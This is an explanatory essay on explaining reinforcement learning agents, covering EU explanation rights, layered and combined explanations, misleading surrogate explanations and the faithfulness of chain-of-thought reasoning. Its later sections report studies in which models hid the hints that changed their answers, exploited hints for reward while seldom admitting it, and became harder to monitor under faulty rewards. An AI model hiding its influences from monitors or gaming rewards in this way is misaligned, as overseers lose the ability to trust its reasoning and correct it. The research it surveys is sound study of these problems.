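Data-protection law already requires more specific explanations of some automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22, states that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" that would let them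 understand which of their data the system used and how. It may also be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

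The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be faithful to the system, so a surrogate that merely agreed with the system would not be enough. A counterfactual can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a lender uses a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise profit over several years, and the agent has learned to refuse people who are likely to repay early, since they pay less interest. Telling an applicant that an extra €200 a month in income would have secured the loan might be true, but it would leave out the principle behind the refusal.

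The judgment concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, not the AI Act. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 of the Act must likewise enable people to challenge a decision.

### When the duties apply, and to which agents

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the logging duty. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a reinforcement learning agent already on the market has to comply may therefore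 depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (European Commission, *Article 86*), and the amendments don't list it among the postponed provisions. It therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's original general starting date (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

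These duties depend on what a system is for, regardless of whether it learned by trial and error. The amendments introduce a code for "AI systems that learn from their environment", but the code describes which systems an assessment body is qualified to check.

| Reinforcement learning system | Duty to keep logs under the AI Act | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that helps to select job applicants | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, but the starting date is uncertain |
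| Agent that controls traffic as a safety component | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Agent in a high-risk medical device | From 2 August 2028 | Only if Annex III also lists its use |
| Agent with a safety function in a factory robot | Through the machinery rules instead, planned by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Agent that plays a video game | None | No |

The amendments treat robots differently because they moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's provisions apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the separate machinery regulation. Cars and aircraft were already in that part of the annex, so an investigation of the pedestrian collision would depend mainly on vehicle law. Other products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, remain under the AI Act's own high-risk rules, according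 to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

The data-protection duty already applies, including to a reinforcement learning agent that uses people's personal data to make significant automated decisions about them, but it may change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a separate proposal to amend data-protection law was still before the European Parliament.

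### Agents that give and demand accounts

All these rules place the duty to explain on people and organisations. Cranefield and Oren propose that agents should also give accounts of their own actions and demand accounts from others. They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake rescue in which a human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries.

A robot carrying supplies to injured people gives way to another robot on an urgent rescue, takes a longer route and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of the injured worsens. The operator asks the delivery robot why it didn't take the direct route, then the rescue robot why it was in the way, and accepts both answers.

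The operator next asks why the delivery robot didn't request a new aerial map. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when the mission is above a certain priority and the current map is at least a day old. The mission's priority was high enough, but the map was only two hours old. This answer gives both a cause and a justification. The operator decides that the rule was at fault, lowers the minimum map age to one hour, and orders the drones to postpone maintenance so that they can update their maps more often.

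A few days later, several drones break down because of the missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. The operator therefore has to give an account, which would not have happened if the inquiry had covered only the machines.

The example also shows how a remedy can cause further harm. Cranefield and Oren warn that repeated inquiries tend to add rules and paperwork for everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. An agent that can demand accounts would have to judge when an inquiry is worth the burden. If a taxi expected to take 20 to 30 minutes takes 31, an inquiry probably isn't worthwhile unless the passenger missed an expensive flight.

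The proposal is a research agenda, and Cranefield and Oren have not built such agents. They list many open problems, including how to select the part of a record that answers a question, how to conduct the debate, and how to tell whether an account is sound. They suggest starting with a simulated rescue in which researchers could test each ability separately.

The debate would be particularly difficult for reinforcement learning agents. The delivery robot could cite its rule about old maps because it was following explicit rules. A robot with a learned policy might have kept going only because requesting a map had a lower Q-value than continuing. A language model could invent a rule that matched this choice, and the operator might accept the rule and change its limit to one hour. The robot would then behave as before, because the rule had never controlled it.

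## Whether one explanation can serve several purposes

Gyevnar and Towers argue against using a single explanation for every purpose. In their view, a good explanation has to be clear to people with limited attention, and it can help them judge when to trust an agent or give them what they need to trace errors. They call it "counterproductive" to aim for all of this at once, because an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault won't help an ordinary user decide how far to trust the agent. A single explanation would still have advantages for a company, which may have to explain the same decision to a developer, a supervisor, a teammate and an investigator. It would cost less to produce and leave less room for contradictory accounts.

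Some experiments support the view that an explanation that serves one purpose may not serve another. In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, the people who came to understand agents' strategies better were no better at choosing a suitable agent for a particular job. *ACTER* (2024) describes a study in which 60 people learned which of an agent's past actions could have been changed to prevent a failure. Half of them also learned which alternative action would have prevented it, but this did not make them better at diagnosing and correcting failures.

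### A system with several layers

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) proposes a system that can explain an agent at several levels and gives each person only the levels they need. The examples below are invented and use the soldier that went north to protect a villager.

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reaction) | How the agent interpreted its input, and how this affected its action | It detected a skeleton near the villager and moved north |
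| First-order (disposition) | The agent's current goal and internal priorities | It is putting protection ahead of killing skeletons |
| Second-order (social) | What the agent predicts that others will do | It expects the villager to carry on farming |
| Nth-order (cultural) | How the agent adapts to what it believes others expect of it | It went around the field because farmers expect soldiers not to trample crops |
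| Meta | How the system produced the explanation | It left out the second skeleton because the question was about the bridge |

Dazeley and colleagues connect the levels by adapting a psychological model of how people explain each other's behaviour. In their version, the Causal XRL Framework, an outcome results from the agent's action or from an event outside its control, such as a slipping wheel. The action results from a goal, and the goal results from the agent's disposition, meaning temporary priorities such as extra caution after a safety alarm. The disposition depends on what the agent perceives and what others expect of it.

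The system would explain all this in a conversation, starting at the highest, most general level and moving down until the person is satisfied. Before answering, it would check the assumptions behind the question. If someone asks a robot why it didn't catch a ball that it never detected, the system would start with perception instead.

This proposal is compatible with much of what Gyevnar and Towers say, because the recipients get different explanations from the same system. Its main attraction is that all the explanations come from the same causal chain, so the supervisor's short answer should agree with the developer's long one.

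However, most reinforcement learning agents lack the upper layers. An agent that has no model of other people's expectations cannot give a faithful explanation of how it adapted to them. Dazeley and colleagues recognise that agents would need additional models for this, and when they wrote, nobody had built the full system for reinforcement learning. They also consider it largely unnecessary to explain an agent's goal when it has a single goal preset by its developer. This is risky because an agent can learn a different goal from the preset one, as the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin did.

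The rule for ending the conversation is another weakness, because a person may be satisfied long before they have what they need. People who judged the Ms. Pacman agents felt they understood nearly useless explanations about as well as the best one. A developer or investigator should be able to choose the level of explanation themselves and continue to the lowest level.

### Combining two explanations

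A single explanation can also contain more than one kind of information. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested this with three agents that drove on a simulated motorway. Each agent earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants had to work out which of two rewards an agent prioritised.

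One explanation, COViz, was a video that showed the agent's car and a red rectangle where the car would have been if it had taken its second-best action and then followed its policy for a few more steps. The other, reward decomposition, was a bar chart that split the expected reward by type. Some participants saw both, and a control group saw only clips of the agent driving.

| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) |
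|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, the combination clearly did better than either part alone. The video shows what would have happened, but not which consequence mattered to the agent. The chart adds the rewards the agent expected, though on its own it doesn't show what the agent would do to earn them. Practice may have helped in the second study, because everyone saw the combination last. The first study doesn't have this problem, because each person saw only one kind of explanation.

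Participants didn't necessarily prefer what helped them most. In the second study, 57 per cent ranked COViz first and 53 per cent ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing".

Amitai and colleagues showed that combining two kinds of content, a video and a chart, can serve one purpose better than one kind alone. They did not test whether the combination serves several purposes. A supervisor with two seconds to act could hardly study both, and an investigator would want to know what the agent observed, which neither contains.

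### Where the purposes conflict

More complete explanations take longer to understand. Dazeley and colleagues cite an experiment by Anderson in which 124 non-experts understood an agent significantly better with two kinds of explanation than with one or none, but the combination took disproportionate mental effort. People can often make that effort when they debug an agent, but not when they supervise it or work alongside it.

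Faithfulness conflicts with simplicity. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, point out that the most reliable explanation of an agent might be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to understand might be a simplified and possibly misleading description. For a robot's teammate, "I'm going to the charger" is enough, even when the truth is "I'll probably go to the charger unless I see more than three cans". A developer trying to find out why the robot sometimes fails to recharge needs the condition about the cans.

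A detailed explanation may contain trade secrets or private data, and it can help an attacker, as the safety explanations in *xSRL* did. A certifier may need to know exactly where an agent fails, but publishing that information could endanger the people who depend on the agent.

The last conflict is between the interests of the people involved. A developer seeking approval for an agent, or defending it after an accident, benefits from an explanation that reassures people, while an investigator wants one that exposes faults. Both could make accurate statements about the same agent and still leave opposite impressions.

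### A misleading explanation that matches the system

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how much such a choice can change people's judgment. Their experiment concerned a classifier rather than a reinforcement learning agent. The classifier predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime.

The researchers first asked 47 law students which facts such a system should and shouldn't use. The students most strongly rejected race and gender, and most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted. They also produced three explanations, each a set of simple rules that almost always gave the same prediction as the classifier.

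Forty-one of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
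| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences were very large. They appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The trick works because an explanation can replace the prohibited features with others that are correlated with them. In the simplest case, two features, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value. The classifier predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation predicts 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0. They always agree, yet the explanation omits the feature that the classifier uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that high agreement cannot rule out a misleading explanation. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate of an agent's policy, though the experiment doesn't show how often one would fool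 people.

The method is also uncomfortably close to good practice. The researchers asked their audience what it cared about and tailored the explanation accordingly, as designers of explanations are supposed to do. Designers should tailor which true causes a person hears about first and in how much detail, but they shouldn't replace those causes with more acceptable ones.

Six other students could explore several explanations of the same classifier interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the classifier. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose the questions.

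### Language models that question a simulator

Language models make it much easier to tailor explanations, because they can answer a question in ordinary words and adjust the amount of detail. But they can also invent a cause for the agent's behaviour. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a method meant to prevent this by making the language model run experiments before it explains anything.

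Suppose a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. AXIS works as follows:

1. It gives the language model a written description of the road, what the car observed and what the vehicles did.
2. The language model sends a query to a driving simulator. It can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle act differently, or ask what a vehicle was doing at a certain moment.
3. The simulator runs the changed scene and returns the results, including the rewards.
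4. The language model drafts an explanation and either sends another query or stops. After at most ten rounds, it writes the final version.

In one scenario, the car stayed in its lane both when the simulator prevented another vehicle from cutting in and when the simulator removed that vehicle. The explanation that the car moved to avoid the other vehicle was therefore based on testing.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated how well each explanation matched one written by the researchers. It also used the explanations to choose the car's goal and next action from four options. Without an explanation, it chose the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right action 53 per cent.

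| Language model | Correctness, 1 to 5 (without → with AXIS) | Right goal | Right next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models. The prediction results were more mixed, and with standard errors of about 10 percentage points, many of the differences could be due to chance. Still, DeepSeek-V3's AXIS explanations made the goal easier to identify and the next action harder to predict, as one would expect if an explanation that suits one purpose doesn't suit another.

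The results probably make AXIS look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers reported the best-rated explanation from all the rounds, which a real user couldn't identify in advance. The judge was also an odd substitute for a person, since it often marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances that many people would find unnecessary. Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human participants.

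AXIS adapts its answers to the question, but these tests did not require it to write for different recipients. Its answers also depend on the simulator. If the simulator leaves out wet roads, no query will reveal that the car brakes badly in the rain.

### Agents that write out their reasoning

Some agents are language models, often trained by reinforcement learning, that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text looks like a ready-made explanation, and many researchers treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

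According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a paper on robots that reason in words, a faithful agent generates its action through its written reasoning rather than alongside it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately.

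The text did influence the agent. When the researchers gave it part of the reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning. But the agent typically settled on its final choice about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, and the agent had almost always settled on its choice before that point, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier. In three cases the researchers examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved in that direction anyway, so an accurate description of the situation was not enough to explain the action.

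How much a model's written reasoning reveals varies with the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read two large models' final answers from their internal activity well before the written reasoning revealed them, especially on easy questions. On hard questions, the models seemed to do more genuine reasoning as they wrote.

Another test is whether a model mentions something that changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. When a model switched to the suggested answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, the reasoning did so in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best.

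The type of hint also mattered, as models acknowledged hints from unauthorised access to the answers 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the automatic classifier used to judge the text, and a different one put the overall average at 82.6 per cent. Young also notes that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time in the new test but only 39 per cent in an earlier evaluation, perhaps partly because the new hints were more explicit.

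A cruder keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Keeping only the answers therefore loses most of this evidence. These rates come from exam questions and could be quite different for an agent acting in an environment.

Training affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such influences more often than ordinary models. It suggests that rewarding only the final answer leaves a model free to discuss whatever helps it, whereas rewarding text that people like may encourage it to leave things out. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a faulty reward function can also make reasoning less revealing. The text may therefore become less informative for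 debugging when the reward is at fault. Young cites an experiment in which models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

A newer agent can behave better than an older one even though its reasoning is harder to check. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released to selected customers in September 2026. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

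### Which purposes tolerate an incomplete account

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the research organisation METR, argues that most safety work does not need a completely faithful chain of thought. It concludes that the chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

The same explanations can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Suppose something improper influences 10 of an agent's 100 decisions, and its stated reasoning mentions the influence in 7 of them. A supervisor who reads all the reasoning can catch those 7, which is far better than catching none. A certifier who reads the reasoning for the other 93 decisions will find nothing wrong, even though 3 of them, about 3 per cent, were also influenced.

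| Purpose | What an incomplete account can do | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Suggest a cause to test | A repair without that test |
| Validation | Reveal some faults | A claim that there are no others |
| Supervision | Give warning of some bad actions | Less attention because the text looks harmless |
| Teaming | Help predict the next action, even without the reasons | Reliance on a plan the agent hasn't settled on |
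| Accountability | Show what the agent wrote at the time | A finding about why it acted |

In the grid world, the agent's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled on one. If the agent announced each preference to a teammate, it would announce moves it then didn't make, as happened with the Overcooked messages.

### One record, several presentations

A possible compromise is to give each recipient a different explanation based on the same evidence. The company would keep one record of what the agent observed and did, its policy version, any reasoning it wrote, and the results of simulations. Where possible, recipients would be able to trace each statement in their explanation back to that record.

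The policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues are a small working example. A program records how often an agent takes each action in each kind of state, and what happens next. A person then proposes a goal, such as docking at the charger. The program estimates the agent's "intention" as the probability that the agent will achieve this goal from its current state, summed over all the routes to it.

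Suppose the can-collecting robot is in a corridor. In the record, it goes from there to the charger 70 per cent of the time, and once there it docks 90 per cent of the time. If this is the only route, its intention to dock is

0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

The program attributes an intention to the robot only if this number reaches a threshold, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe as the recipient's level of scepticism. A teammate who wants to hear only about intentions the robot is likely to carry out might set it at 0.8 and not be told about docking yet. A supervisor worried about a fall down the stairs might want a warning at 0.05. A developer could ignore the threshold and look at the counts. All three presentations come from the same evidence, so anyone who can see the record can check whether they are consistent.

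This arrangement eases the conflict between completeness and speed, because the supervisor gets a short warning now and the investigator gets the details later. It also helps with simplicity, as long as somebody checks the short versions against the record beforehand, since the supervisor can't do this in two seconds.

Explanations drawn from a shared record of an agent's behaviour are limited by what was recorded. If every recorded CoinRun level had its coin at the right-hand end, a policy graph would show a strong intention to reach the coin even if the agent had only learned to move right, and every explanation based on the graph would repeat the mistake. The graph also describes only behaviour, not the policy's internal workings, so a developer may still need other methods to find the cause of a fault.

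Presenting the same record differently to each audience doesn't settle who may see what. If only a regulator or a court sees the trade secrets, the public has to trust the regulator's or court's reading of the record. Different presentations also don't remove the conflict of interest, because a company that controls the record can decide what to log, which simulations to run and which true statements to put in the summary. Investigators therefore need direct access to the record and a working copy of the agent, so they can ask questions the company did not choose.
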